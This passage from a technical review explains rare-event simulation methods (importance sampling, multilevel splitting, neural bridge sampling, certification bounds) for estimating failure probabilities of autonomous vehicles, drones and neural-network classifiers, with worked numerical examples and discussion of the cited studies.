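One remedy is to train several proposals together. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, assign each provisional failure to the bell curve most likely to have produced it. They then refit each curve to its own failures, setting its centre to their weighted average and its width to their weighted spread. The weights use the density of the whole mixture. One of their four test problems has two inputs and three separate failure regions, with a total probability of 0.35%. With six curves and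 50 draws from each per iteration, the typical error was 10%. An earlier method with a single proposal and 200 draws per iteration had an error of 73%.

The tester doesn't know in advance how many curves to use. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) starts with 20 and removes the redundant ones during learning. It also replaces the hard provisional threshold with a smooth one, as an earlier version of the cross-entropy method did, so that every run contributes to the refit. Its main safeguard is a second set of distributions with heavy tails, which produce extreme values much more often than bell curves do. All the early draws come from this second set, and its share then shrinks.

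They ran each method 50 times on a harder version of the same three-region problem. The earlier method with three components gave an average estimate 24% away from the true value, although its estimates varied by only 7% between repetitions. It missed the third region almost every time, so agreement between repetitions was not evidence of accuracy. Doubling the number of components increased the error to 31%. The safeguarded method's error was 8%. Its heavy-tailed share can help find a region during learning, but that share falls to almost nothing by the last iteration, so it can't protect the final estimate if learning has missed a region.

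Drawing a fixed share of runs from the operating distribution protects the final estimate. If that share is η, no weight can exceed 1/η, so a share of 10% caps every weight at 10. In the two-sided wind example, this cap reduces the number of draws needed for a 10% error from about 10^17 to about 8 million, which is still five times as many as naive sampling needs. The cap limits the error from an unknown kind of failure, but the tester still has to find that kind of failure to need fewer draws than naive sampling.

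### Predicting the score before running the simulator

A surrogate model predicts a run's score without simulating it, so testers can evaluate far more situations than they could with the simulator alone. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a predicted score and its uncertainty, to compute each situation's chance of failing. The proposal distribution favours situations that are both likely under the operating distribution and likely to fail. A share of the samples, starting at 30% and shrinking slowly, still comes from the operating distribution.

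Every simulation improves the surrogate and counts towards the estimate. Renganathan and Booth first estimate how often the surrogate predicts failure, using a very large number of predictions, which take little compute. They then use the real simulations to estimate how much the surrogate's errors change the result, and add that correction to the first estimate.

One test used a formula with two inputs and four failure regions. The five starting points missed three of the regions, but the method had found all four by its 45th evaluation. The failure probability was 9.1 in 100,000, and the estimate settled after about 200 evaluations. Naive sampling would need 1.1 million evaluations for a 10% error. The method found the regions and settled on an estimate this quickly largely because there were only two inputs, and a few hundred points can map a smooth function of two variables almost completely.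 They also prove that the proposal converges to the failure distribution as the number of evaluations grows without limit. Their other test problems were a second two-input formula, a cantilever beam with four inputs and a twisted shaft with five. None involved a learned system, and the highway test had about 100 times as many inputs as the shaft.

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) does test learned systems. Its surrogate is a neural network trained on earlier runs to separate dangerous situations from safe ones. An optimisation program finds the most probable situation that the network classifies as dangerous, excludes the region beyond it, and repeats the search until none remain. The proposal is an equal mixture of bell curves centred on these points. In the two-sided wind example, with an accurate network, the program would find 4 and then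 −4 (or the reverse), giving the same mixture that solved the problem earlier.

Arief and colleagues report reaching a 10% error with 43 times fewer samples than naive sampling. The gain was more than 600-fold when they estimated how often a traffic-sign classifier makes mistakes. The search covers every point the surrogate predicts to be dangerous, but it can miss a failure region absent from the surrogate's training data. They therefore compare the method with a more cautious one that enlarges the predicted dangerous region and estimates an upper bound on the failure probability.

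Generative models can also learn to produce dangerous situations directly. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) trains simulated drivers with one reward for endangering the tested car and another for driving as people do. The second reward makes the crashes more believable, but it is not an importance weight. To estimate a failure probability from these crashes, a tester must also be able to compute how likely the generator was to produce each one. This is possible with normalizing flows, which Renganathan and Booth mention as an alternative way to build proposals. These neural networks reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps, so the tester can calculate the exact probability density of every sample.

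## Reaching a rare failure through intermediate levels

Multilevel splitting estimates a small failure probability by lowering a provisional threshold in stages, as the cross-entropy method does. But at each stage it keeps the most dangerous runs and alters them slightly to make new ones, without using a proposal distribution or importance weights. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces the idea to 1950s studies of particles and polymers. Engineers call a common version of the method subset simulation.

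Take a series of falling thresholds γ₁, γ₂, ..., γₘ that ends at the real one, γ. A run below the last threshold is also below all the others, so

p = P(f ≤ γ₁) × P(f ≤ γ₂ | f ≤ γ₁) × ... × P(f ≤ γₘ | f ≤ γₘ₋₁),

where the bar means "given that". Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest number of runs, even when their product is tiny. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, sets out the usual procedure:

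1. Draw N runs from the operating distribution and rank them by safety score.
2. Keep the worst tenth. The first threshold lies just above their scores, and the first factor is 0.1.
3. Start a Markov chain from each kept run, with the current threshold in place of the real one. When the chain rejects a change, the old run counts again. Chains of ten runs bring the batch back to N.
4. Rank the new batch, keep its worst tenth, and continue until at least a tenth of a batch are real failures.
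5. Multiply together a factor of 0.1 for each threshold passed and the share of failures in the last batch.

Each level supplies the starting points for the next, so the chains can start without a known failure. The last batch contains a sample of failures for engineers to study.

### Five levels of one in ten

Suppose a run fails when the gust of wind, X, exceeds 4.26, which happens with probability 1 in 100,000. Each level keeps a tenth of the runs from the one before, so the thresholds end up near 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26. Although gusts above 4.26 are very rare overall, they make up a tenth of the gusts above 3.72.

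With 1,000 independent runs per level, each factor has a relative error of √(0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or 9.5%. The squares of the errors add up for independent factors, so the product has a relative error of √5 × 9.5%, or about 21%. The five levels take about 5,000 runs. Naive sampling with 5,000 runs would produce 0.05 failures on average, and none 95% of the time. It would need 2.2 million runs to reach the same 21% relative error.

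Splitting's advantage over naive sampling grows as failures become rarer. For a probability of 1 in 10 billion, splitting needs ten levels instead of five, and twice as many runs per level to keep the total error at 21%. That is four times as many runs in total, while naive sampling needs 100,000 times as many.

### What correlated runs cost

These figures assume that every level starts with independent runs from exactly the right distribution. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that the estimate is then unbiased. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) points out that real applications rarely meet this condition, because successive runs in a Markov chain resemble one another.

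The usual correction multiplies the squared error of each level after the first by 1 + c, where c measures the correlation within the chains. If c is 3, an estimate from a batch of 1,000 runs is as precise as one from 250 independent runs, and the error in the five-level example rises from 21% to 39%. The size of the chain's steps affects c. Small steps produce runs that nearly copy the previous one, while large steps usually leave the dangerous region, so the chain rejects them and repeats the old run. Zuev recommends adjusting the step size until the chain accepts between 30% and 50% of steps.

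In one of Zuev's examples, the true probability was 1 in 10 billion. Subset simulation estimated it at 1.58 in 10 billion using 9,100 runs. That is an error of 58%, about twice the ideal error of roughly 30% for that many runs. One result isn't enough to tell whether correlation or chance was responsible. Naive sampling with the same number of runs would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

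When a simulation unfolds over time, a tester can branch it partway through instead of altering its inputs. The method copies a dangerous run up to the moment it first crosses the threshold, then simulates the rest with new random numbers. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that this version gives unbiased estimates for any score and any number of runs, if the tester handles ties between scores correctly. A poor score still makes the estimates vary widely. The tester must also be able to save and restore the state of both the simulator and the driving software.

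### How often noise fools a classifier

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) brought splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They asked how often a slightly altered image makes a classifier err, while earlier researchers had mostly asked whether any such image exists. They measured robustness by the probability of an error under a stated input distribution, here random noise that changes each pixel of a given image by at most ε. The safety score is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class, and the network errs when this falls to zero.

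The first test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal proofs had already shown which of 500 properties the network could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172 properties that the network could violate and none of the other 328. Naive sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of the 172. A typical splitting estimate took about 3 seconds, and a naive one took about 3 minutes.

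The number of network evaluations that splitting needs depends heavily on the length of the chains. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 points and 1,000 chain steps per point, or 10 million evaluations at each level, although they found that 100 steps gave much the same estimates on this test. With 1,000 steps, splitting takes about 50 million evaluations to estimate a violation probability of 1 in 100,000. Naive sampling with 50 million draws would produce about 500 violations and be at least as accurate. For a probability of 1 in 10 billion, splitting needs about 100 million evaluations and naive sampling about a trillion.

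The image tests used handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The largest network, for CIFAR-100, had about 2 million parameters. Where errors were common enough for naive sampling to measure, the two methods agreed closely. The naive checks used 5 billion draws each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only 5 million for CIFAR-100, which is too few to measure error rates below about 1 in a million with much precision.

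In a test on digits, Webb and colleagues used splitting to follow estimates far below that, down to a cut-off of exp(−250), or about 3 in 10^109. Errors this rare may still lie quite close to the original image, where somebody looking for them could find them. A digit image has 784 pixels, and the chance that random noise leaves all of them within 73% of their permitted range is about as small. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest error may matter more when there is an adversary. These probabilities also don't predict errors on real photographs, because uniform pixel noise isn't the distribution of inputs a system meets in use.

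The measure can still reveal changes that a yes-or-no test would miss. As a digit classifier was trained to resist noise of up to 0.1 (where pixel values run from 0 to 1), its robustness to noise of 0.2 improved, but its robustness to noise of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds.

### Replacing thresholds with a slope

A sharp threshold can't tell the Markov chain which way to move. Like Delecki and colleagues, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use a gradual penalty instead. At stage k, each situation x has the weight

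ρₖ(x) = P0(x) · exp(−βₖ · max(f(x) − γ, 0)).

With β₀ = 0, this is the operating distribution. As β grows, the penalty suppresses runs that don't fail, especially those with the highest scores, and the distribution approaches the failure distribution. The chain uses the gradient of the score to move toward failure and the gradient of P0 to move toward likely situations.

Let Zₖ be the sum of ρₖ(x) over all x. Failing runs carry no penalty, so p is the product of the ratios Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ for all the stages, multiplied by the share of runs that fail at the last one. Each ratio comes from the runs of two neighbouring stages:

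Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ ≈ (average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) over stage k−1) / (average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) over stage k).

Suppose that 20% of the runs at one stage fail, and that the next penalty divides the weight of every other run by 25. The true ratio is 0.2 + 0.8/25 = 0.232. The numerator is 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36. At the next stage, 86.2% of runs fail, so the denominator is 0.862 + 0.138 × 5 = 1.55, and 0.36/1.55 gives 0.232 again.

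With real samples, the estimate is accurate when the two distributions overlap well. Sinha and colleagues therefore train a normalizing flow at each stage to transform the runs to follow a standard normal distribution. This brings neighbouring distributions closer together and helps the chain move.

They gave each method the same number of simulations, between 71,000 and 111,000 depending on the test, and repeated each test ten times. The table gives the typical relative error of a single estimate:

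| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Naive | Splitting | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified controller | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The verified controller is a neural network that drives an underpowered car out of a valley. Other researchers had proved that it earns a reward above 90 from every starting position in a given range, provided the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, which the proof doesn't cover, and in 50 million naive runs it fell short of that reward about 1.6 times in 100,000.

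The last two rows are for learned policies that steer a simulated racing car from images. Their average rewards were almost identical, at 903 and 899, but the policy with the higher average was about 2.6 times as likely to fail badly, with a reward of 150 or less. Repeating the neural bridge estimates ten times showed this difference reliably and took 1.9 million simulations. With one estimate per policy, the difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error, which is too small to be reliable. The simulator couldn't supply gradients, so Sinha and colleagues took them from a surrogate model.

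Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error in every test, but the comparison may overstate its advantage over splitting. For splitting, Sinha and colleagues replaced only the safest 10% of runs at each level and used ten chain steps. Webb and colleagues replaced 90%, used up to 2,000 steps, and found that keeping too many runs biased the estimates. Naive sampling's low error on the verified controller also looks like luck. By the usual formula, its error should have been about 79%, so splitting was probably no worse there.

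### A likelier failure behind a rise in the score

Splitting follows the score, so it may move away from the most likely failure. Suppose that gusts from the right (positive X) push an aircraft toward an obstacle, which it hits when X exceeds 4.5. Gusts from the left (negative X) push it away from the obstacle, so the score rises. Just short of X = −4, however, the rudder reaches its limit, the aircraft goes out of control and the score drops sharply. The left-hand failure is more likely, with a probability of 3.2 in 100,000, compared with 0.34 in 100,000 for the right-hand one.

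With 1,000 runs per level, the first batch has a 3% chance of containing a gust below −4. In the other 97% of attempts, the worst tenth of runs all have gusts from the right. The method follows these to the obstacle, and the resulting estimate is about 0.34 in 100,000, a tenth of the true total. If a gust below −4 turns up, its descendants make up a tenth of the batch two levels later, which ends the search with an estimate of about 1 in 1,000, nearly 30 times too high. The average over all attempts is roughly right, but there is almost a three in four chance that ten attempts would all miss the left-hand failure.

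Neural bridge sampling has the same weakness. Its penalty suppresses the high-scoring runs on the left, and the gradient there points to the right.

*The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives a milder case, in which the score falls slowly at first toward the more likely failure and quickly toward one about 110 times rarer. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) reports 100 attempts at this case using subset simulation with 500 runs per level. The true probability was 3.2 in 100,000. In 77 attempts, the method never explored the area around the more likely failure, and its estimates were far too low. The other 23 estimates tended to be too high. The average over all 100 attempts was a tolerable 2.4 in 100,000, but hardly any single estimate was close to the true probability.

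Kinnear and DiazDelaO's remedy divides the situations into groups and keeps the worst runs of each group. It forms the groups by simulating the midpoint between pairs of runs. If the midpoint is safer than both runs, they probably belong to different failures. This would not help with the rudder, because scores in the first batch would normally fall steadily from left to right, and every midpoint's score would lie between the scores of its two runs.

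A better score would be the smaller of two margins, the distance to the obstacle and the rudder's remaining travel, because the first level would then keep runs on both sides. Bréhier and colleagues recommend comparing estimates made with different scores. Their branching method is unbiased for every score, so confidence intervals that don't overlap indicate that at least one set of estimates has missed something or needs more repetitions.

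Splitting can also lose a kind of failure by chance, even when the score leads to all of them. In another of Breitung's examples, with four equally likely failure regions, only 9 of 50 attempts found all four. Breitung expects this to make the estimate too low, but the regions are mirror images with the same conditional probabilities, so losing one should hardly affect the estimate. An engineer would still see only some of the ways the system fails.

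### Levels or a learned proposal

Splitting is a better choice than a learned proposal when many random quantities affect the outcome, or when a few bell curves can't match the shape of the failure region. In these cases a learned proposal would produce very uneven importance weights, which is why Webb and colleagues rejected the cross-entropy method. Zuev shows subset simulation working with 1,000 inputs, though in an easy case where the score depended only on their sum.

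A learned proposal is more attractive than splitting when each simulation is slow. After learning, the final runs are independent and can all happen at once, and the tester may be able to reuse the proposal on the next version of the software. The simulations in a Markov chain must run one after another. In the five-level example, with chains of ten, splitting takes 36 rounds after the first batch, or a little over an hour at two minutes per simulation. With 1,000 steps per level, it would take more than five days, no matter how many machines the tester had. Helal and Elvira combine the two approaches by using levels to choose runs and fitting their bell curves to those runs.

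Both approaches need a graded score that starts falling well before each important kind of failure occurs, in situations common enough to appear in the early batches.

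## How far a small estimate can be trusted

A kind of failure that is missing from the early batches usually stays missing from the final estimate, and the error that the tester computes doesn't reveal it. Suppose a campaign of 10,000 weighted runs ends with an estimate of 1 failure in a million and a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.1 in a million. Suppose also that the operating distribution and the simulator are exactly right. It is tempting to conclude that the system fails about once in a million runs. That conclusion rests on three premises:

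1. The tester drew the runs independently from a known proposal and weighted them correctly.
2. The proposal gives every possible failure some probability, so the estimate is right on average.
3. The spread of the weighted results shows how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth.

Suppose a second kind of failure occurs in 9 runs in a million, but the proposal produces it only once in a billion runs (these figures are invented). The first two premises still hold because rare, enormous estimates keep the average right, as in the two-sided wind example. But in almost every campaign, the tester reports a failure rate of about 1 in a million when the true rate is 10 in a million.

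The third premise is the false one, because the spread reflects only the failures in the sample. The tester may conclude that about one run in a million fails in the ways the proposal produces often enough, but the interval gives no information about other kinds of failure.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for the wind example. As failures become rarer, the true relative variance grows exponentially, while the relative variance in the sample grows only slowly. The missed side can also be the more common one. If the proposal stays centred at 4 but failures on the other side begin at −3, the true failure probability is about 44 times the estimate.

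The same estimate does give a lower bound on the failure rate. Weights are never negative, so an estimate that is right on average can exceed 20 times the true value in at most 5% of campaigns. If the estimate is 1 in a million, the true failure rate is therefore at least 1 in 20 million, with 95% confidence, even if the proposal missed some failures. A comparable upper bound requires further assumptions.

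### When a missed failure does little harm

Statisticians usually judge a rare-event method by its relative variance, which must not grow exponentially as failures become rarer. To meet this standard, the proposal has to cover every dominating point (the most likely failure in each separate failure region), even though some of these regions may contribute almost nothing to p.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that this standard is too strict. A huge weight that turns up once in a billion campaigns inflates the variance but will not affect any campaign that a tester actually runs. They propose judging an estimator by how likely its estimate is to fall within a stated fraction of p, given a realistic number of runs.

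Let p₁ be the probability of the failures that the proposal targets, and p₂ that of the rest. Let s be the chance that a run from the proposal produces one of the rest, and v the relative variance of a single run as an estimate of p₁. Bai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the relative error is at most

√( v / (N(ε − Ns)) ) + p₂/p,

provided that Ns is less than ε. Take v = 4.5, N = 10,000 and ε = 5%, with a 1% chance that any of the other failures appears during the campaign. The first term is then 10.6%. If the other failures make up 1% of the total, the estimate is within about 12% of the truth with 95% probability. If they make up half, the guarantee weakens to 61%. More runs improve the estimate only up to a point, because they also make an enormous weight more likely.

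In one of their tests, the event was a ten-step random walk crossing a limit, and it had ten dominating points. A proposal centred on the first point alone gave a probability estimate of 9.15 ± 0.52 in 100 million, and one that used all ten gave 9.23 ± 1.12. Failures belonging to the other nine points made up about 15% of the total, but those points lay close enough to the first that the single-point proposal still produced such failures in 0.4% of its draws.

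Another test estimated how often random noise makes a small digit classifier err. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, and more remained. Estimates that used between 1 and 41 of these points were almost identical, and they agreed with estimates from 10 million naive draws at the noise levels where naive sampling found enough errors.

The general result assumes a distribution without heavy tails, a finite number of dominating points, and a proposal that covers the most likely failure, or all of them if several are equally likely. Bai and colleagues present their criterion as a complement to the older one, which they consider safer when a tester can find every dominating point. For the digit classifier, an optimisation program could analyse the network and identify its most likely error. A tester with a black-box car cannot prove that the search found the most likely failure,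 and it may have missed it.

### An upper bound from safe runs

To account for missed failures, Arief and colleagues estimate the probability of a larger set that is certain to contain every failure. This requires assuming that if a situation fails, every situation at least as severe in every respect also fails, a property they call orthogonal monotonicity. Under this assumption, one safe run shows that many other situations are also safe. If the tested car stops in time when the car ahead is 20 metres away and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it will also stop in time if the gap is longer and the braking gentler.

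The method, called Deep-PrAE, uses this assumption as follows:

1. Take a first batch of runs from any sampling method and label each one safe or failed.
2. Mark as safe every situation that is no more severe, in any respect, than some safe run.
3. Train a neural network to separate the safe runs from the failed ones, then adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the marked region.
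4. Treat everything else as a failure. This enlarged set contains every real failure and some safe situations.
5. Find all the dominating points of the enlarged set, centre a bell curve on each, and estimate the set's probability by importance sampling.

The last step needs no simulations, because the network's output determines which situations belong to the set. The search for dominating points is the same as in the surrogate method described earlier, and Bai, Huang and colleagues had already worked it out in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020).

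Arief and colleagues prove that their estimate is a probabilistic upper bound on the true failure probability p. The chance that it falls below p by more than a chosen fraction is at most a chosen δ, and the number of samples needed grows only as a power of log(1/p). They call this guarantee a relaxed efficiency certificate. A poor network makes the bound loose but not invalid.

In a test with two inputs and failure probabilities as low as about 4 in 10^24, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve gave estimates about 50% too low, though their apparent relative error was usually below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE's upper bound stayed above the true value throughout, even though its first batch came from the faulty cross-entropy run. In a random-walk test, Deep-PrAE's bounds were at most 2.5 times the true value.

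Another test simulated a simple automatic driver following a car whose driver changed speed at random 15 times in a minute. Naive sampling found no crash in 10,000 runs. The single-curve and splitting estimates were lower than those of two more flexible methods, which suggests that they missed some crashes, but nobody knew the true value. The crash region looked monotone in plots of a few pairs of inputs, which is reasonable evidence but not proof that it is monotone in all 15 inputs.

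Many driving scenarios are not monotone. In the red-light experiment by Fremont and colleagues, the distance between the cars when the light changed ranged from 10 to 30 metres, and most failures occurred between 15 and 25. A tester who treated shorter distances as more severe might see a safe run at 12 metres and wrongly mark all longer distances as safe. Arief and colleagues offer no guarantee for such cases, but they suggest training a model to re-describe the situations so that the failures become monotone.

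Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable if the number of runs is small. If all possible situations are divided into a million equally likely groups, 10,000 runs can visit at most 10,000 of them, however cleverly the tester chooses the runs. Unless the tester knows how the results in one group relate to those in another, any of the remaining 990,000 groups could consist entirely of failures.

### Exact bounds from counting

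Ordinary runs drawn from the operating distribution give an exact upper bound on the failure probability p without any assumption about the shape of the failures. The bound follows from the binomial distribution of K, the number of failures in N independent runs. It is the largest p at which N runs would produce K or fewer failures with probability at least β. Over many repeated campaigns, the bound is at or above the true p at least 1 − β of the time, for any N and any p.

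With no failures, the bound is almost exactly ln(1/β)/N, and the earlier rule of 3/N is the case β = 5%. For 99.9% confidence, ln(1,000) is 6.9, and certifying a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 takes about 690,000 runs without a failure. Each failure raises the number:

| Failures observed | Runs to certify p below 1 in 100,000 | Runs to certify p below 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 690,000 | 6.9 million |
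| 1 | 920,000 | 9.2 million |
| 3 | 1.3 million | 13 million |
| 10 | 2.4 million | 24 million |

The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance. If the tester adds runs after each failure until the bound looks good enough, the bound no longer holds with 99.9% confidence.

Good systems often fail this test. A system with a true failure probability of 1 in a million is ten times better than the required 1 in 100,000, but it still has a 50% chance of failing at least once in 690,000 runs. A system that is only twice as good as required has a 3% chance of completing those runs without a failure.

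### A guarantee for weighted runs

Exact binomial bounds don't apply to importance sampling, because each failure is weighted instead of counting as one. The usual interval for weighted runs assumes their average follows a bell curve, which is accurate only for large samples. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that holds for any number of runs.

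Their proposal uses the safeguard described earlier, a fixed share η of ordinary runs, so no weight exceeds 1/η. If p̂ is the estimate and V the sample variance of the weighted results, then with probability at least 1 − β,

p ≤ p̂ + √( 2V ln(2/β) / N ) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3η(N − 1)).

The second term covers the spread in the sample. The third covers failures the sample may have missed and depends only on the number of runs, the share η and the confidence level. The bound therefore still holds when the proposal misses a kind of failure.

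That protection requires many runs when the probability is very small. With 99.9% confidence and half the runs from the operating distribution, the third term alone is about 35/N. Pushing it below 1 in a million takes about 35 million runs, roughly five times as many as an ordinary campaign with no failures needs for the same bound. The weighted bound is more useful when failures are common enough to appear in ordinary runs and the tester wants a bound close to the true rate.

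Both systems that Dietrich and colleagues tested failed about 1% of the time. One was a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. A million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38% on its failure rate at 99.9999% confidence. The exact binomial bound was 1.43%, and a reference estimate from 100 million runs was 1.37%. The learned failure region didn't contain every failure, but the weighted estimate still included those outside it because 85% of the runs came from the operating distribution. The other system was a car braking behind another car, and it crashed in 0.845% of cases. With N runs, the gap between the bound and the true crash rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for the binomial bound shrank in proportion to 1/√N.

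### Proving part and testing the rest

A tester can also save runs by proving that the system works in some conditions and simulating only the others. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) extends Scenic to support this. The tester divides the system into components and writes a contract for each one, stating what the component guarantees and under what assumptions. The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulations with an exact binomial bound, a proof in Lean (a language for computer-checked mathematics), or an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification.

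In ScenicProver's first example, an automatic braking system has to keep a car more than 5 metres behind the one ahead. It uses the median of three distance readings, one each from a radar, a laser and a camera. The tester assumes that the radar is accurate to 0.1 metres when the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate in clear weather. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is also accurate, whatever the camera's reading. These conditions cover about 35% of situations, which ScenicProver counts as passed without simulating them.

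Eight hours of testing the perception system in all conditions certified that it was accurate in at least 92.55% of runs. With the proof, eight hours certified 95.59%. The argument also assumes that the brakes respond as specified at least 99% of the time. In the worst case, the two kinds of failure never coincide, so the chance that both parts work is at least 95.59% + 99% − 100%, or 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the proof. Each part's bound has 99.9% confidence, so the combined bound has 99.8%. More perception testing could not raise the combined bound above 99%, because the assumed bound for the brakes would stay at 99%.

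The raw counts cast some doubt on this improvement. In the full test, 6.1% of the runs that were not rejected failed. In the second test, 5.4% of the runs outside the guaranteed conditions failed. If the guarantees had held in the simulator, the failure rate over all conditions should have been about 3.6%, and the gap between that and 6.1% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the simulated sensors did not meet their guarantees, or the two tests differed in some other way. Most of the three-point gain comes from this difference in failure rates rather than from the extra runs.

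The second, clearer example is a drone that has to fly along a wall. It must approach the wall and the ground when it is far from them, but never come within a metre of either. Assumed guarantees for its sensors and motors, together with Lean proofs about its software, cover the 53% of situations with good satellite reception and light wind. Eight hours of ordinary testing produced 1,752 runs without a failure, which certified a success rate of at least 99.61% at 99.9% confidence. With the proof, 1,738 simulated runs and 1,980 runs credited without simulation certified at least 99.81% at the same confidence.

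Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the Lean proofs for the braking example by hand. For the drone example, they used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and needed only a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and checks the finished proofs, so a faulty proof would not pass.

These certified failure rates are still far above one in a million. The drone may fail in up to 0.19% of runs, 1,900 times that rate, and the braking system in up to 5.4%, 54,000 times that rate. At the speed of the drone runs, one machine would need 3.6 years of runs without a failure to certify one in a million, or 1.7 years with the proof. Certifying it in eight hours would require the proof to cover all but about 0.025% of situations.

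### Reusing runs of road segments

Statistical model checking estimates how often a system meets a specification from a sample of runs. Long routes are slow to simulate, and many of them contain the same kinds of road. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) simulates each kind of segment separately and combines the results. It uses four segments: a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve.

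Runs of one segment don't start in the same mix of states as cars arriving from another, so the runs need to be weighted. Suppose that half the intersection runs start at 5 metres per second and half at 10, and that the car breaks the specification in 2% of the slow runs and 10% of the fast ones. The plain average is 6%. If 80% of cars leaving the straight road travel at 10 metres per second and the rest at 5, the fast runs need a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the slow ones 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the weighted average is 8.4%. With many speeds, positions and headings, Pomalapally and colleagues estimate the distributions of the runs' starting states and the arriving cars' states by placing a small bell curve on each observed state and adding the curves.

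The method assumes that the car's future depends only on its current state, and it separately tracks any history that matters to the specification, such as how many times the car has nearly stopped. The distribution of states in which cars reach the intersection must also overlap with the distribution of states in which the intersection runs start. If some cars arrive at 15 metres per second and no intersection run started near that speed, the same under-coverage occurs at the boundary between the two segments, and no weighting can supply the missing results.

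They tested seven routes against four specifications, making 28 cases, and compared each estimate with one from 1,000 simulations of the whole route. The median deviation was 0.033 and the mean was 0.039. Sampling error probably explains part of these deviations, since an estimate from 1,000 runs has a standard error of up to 0.016. The largest deviation was 0.116, where the method gave 0.426 and direct simulation gave 0.310. In that case, the route had a straight road followed by the other three segments in random order, and the specification required the car to hold a large steering angle for three steps. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute the error to a mismatch between the states in which segments ended and the states in which the next ones began.

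In 15 minutes, the segment method produced on average 14.6 times as many runs as whole-route simulation. Its estimates deviated from its own earlier results by an average of 0.029, compared with 0.039 for whole-route simulation. However, the segments ran in parallel and so used more computing. When both methods had equal total computing for each case, the deviations were nearly the same, at 0.038 and 0.039. The segment method therefore saves computing mainly when a tester reuses the same segment runs for many routes.

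The results are estimates with no guarantee of accuracy, because the weights rely on approximate densities. The probabilities in the 28 cases ranged from about 1% to more than 99%. An error of 0.033 is tolerable for a probability of 0.6, but it is 33,000 times as large as a failure probability of one in a million.

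## Using failures to find causes and retrain

To repair a system, an engineer needs to know why it fails as well as how often. Retraining on one failing example may fix only that example, so the engineer has to work from it to the class of conditions in which the system fails for the same reason, and then to the fault in the training data or the design. Suppose a detector misses one white van at dusk. The class might be white vans at dusk, pale vehicles in low light, or vans in general. The fault might be a training set with few pictures taken at dusk, a batch of vans labelled as buildings, or a network that shrinks its images until faint edges disappear.

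### One car reported as three

Fremont and colleagues worked through these steps with SqueezeDet, the car detector they had trained on 4,000 generated images. One image showed a single car from behind at a slight angle, and the detector detected three cars. They wrote nine Scenic programs that each kept some features of this scene and varied others, and they tested the detector on 150 images from each. Recall was at least 98.6% for every program, so nearly all the errors were false detections.

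| What the program varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Position, heading and colour, slightly | 62.8% |
| Position, but staying close to the camera | 53.1% |
| Position, at the same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| Position and angle | 67.5% |
| Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, staying close at the same apparent angle | 52.4% |
| Position and model, staying close | 58.6% |

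On ordinary test images, the detector's precision was about 83%. Changing only the background left precision at 50.5%, so the original background probably wasn't the main cause. Changing the model and colour brought precision almost back to normal, so the original model or colour evidently contributed. With the car anywhere on the road, letting its angle vary raised precision from 58.9% to 67.5%, while keeping the car close lowered precision to 52.4%. Among close cars, varying the model made little difference (53.1% against 58.6%). Fremont and colleagues therefore chose "car close to the camera" as the class and let the model vary.

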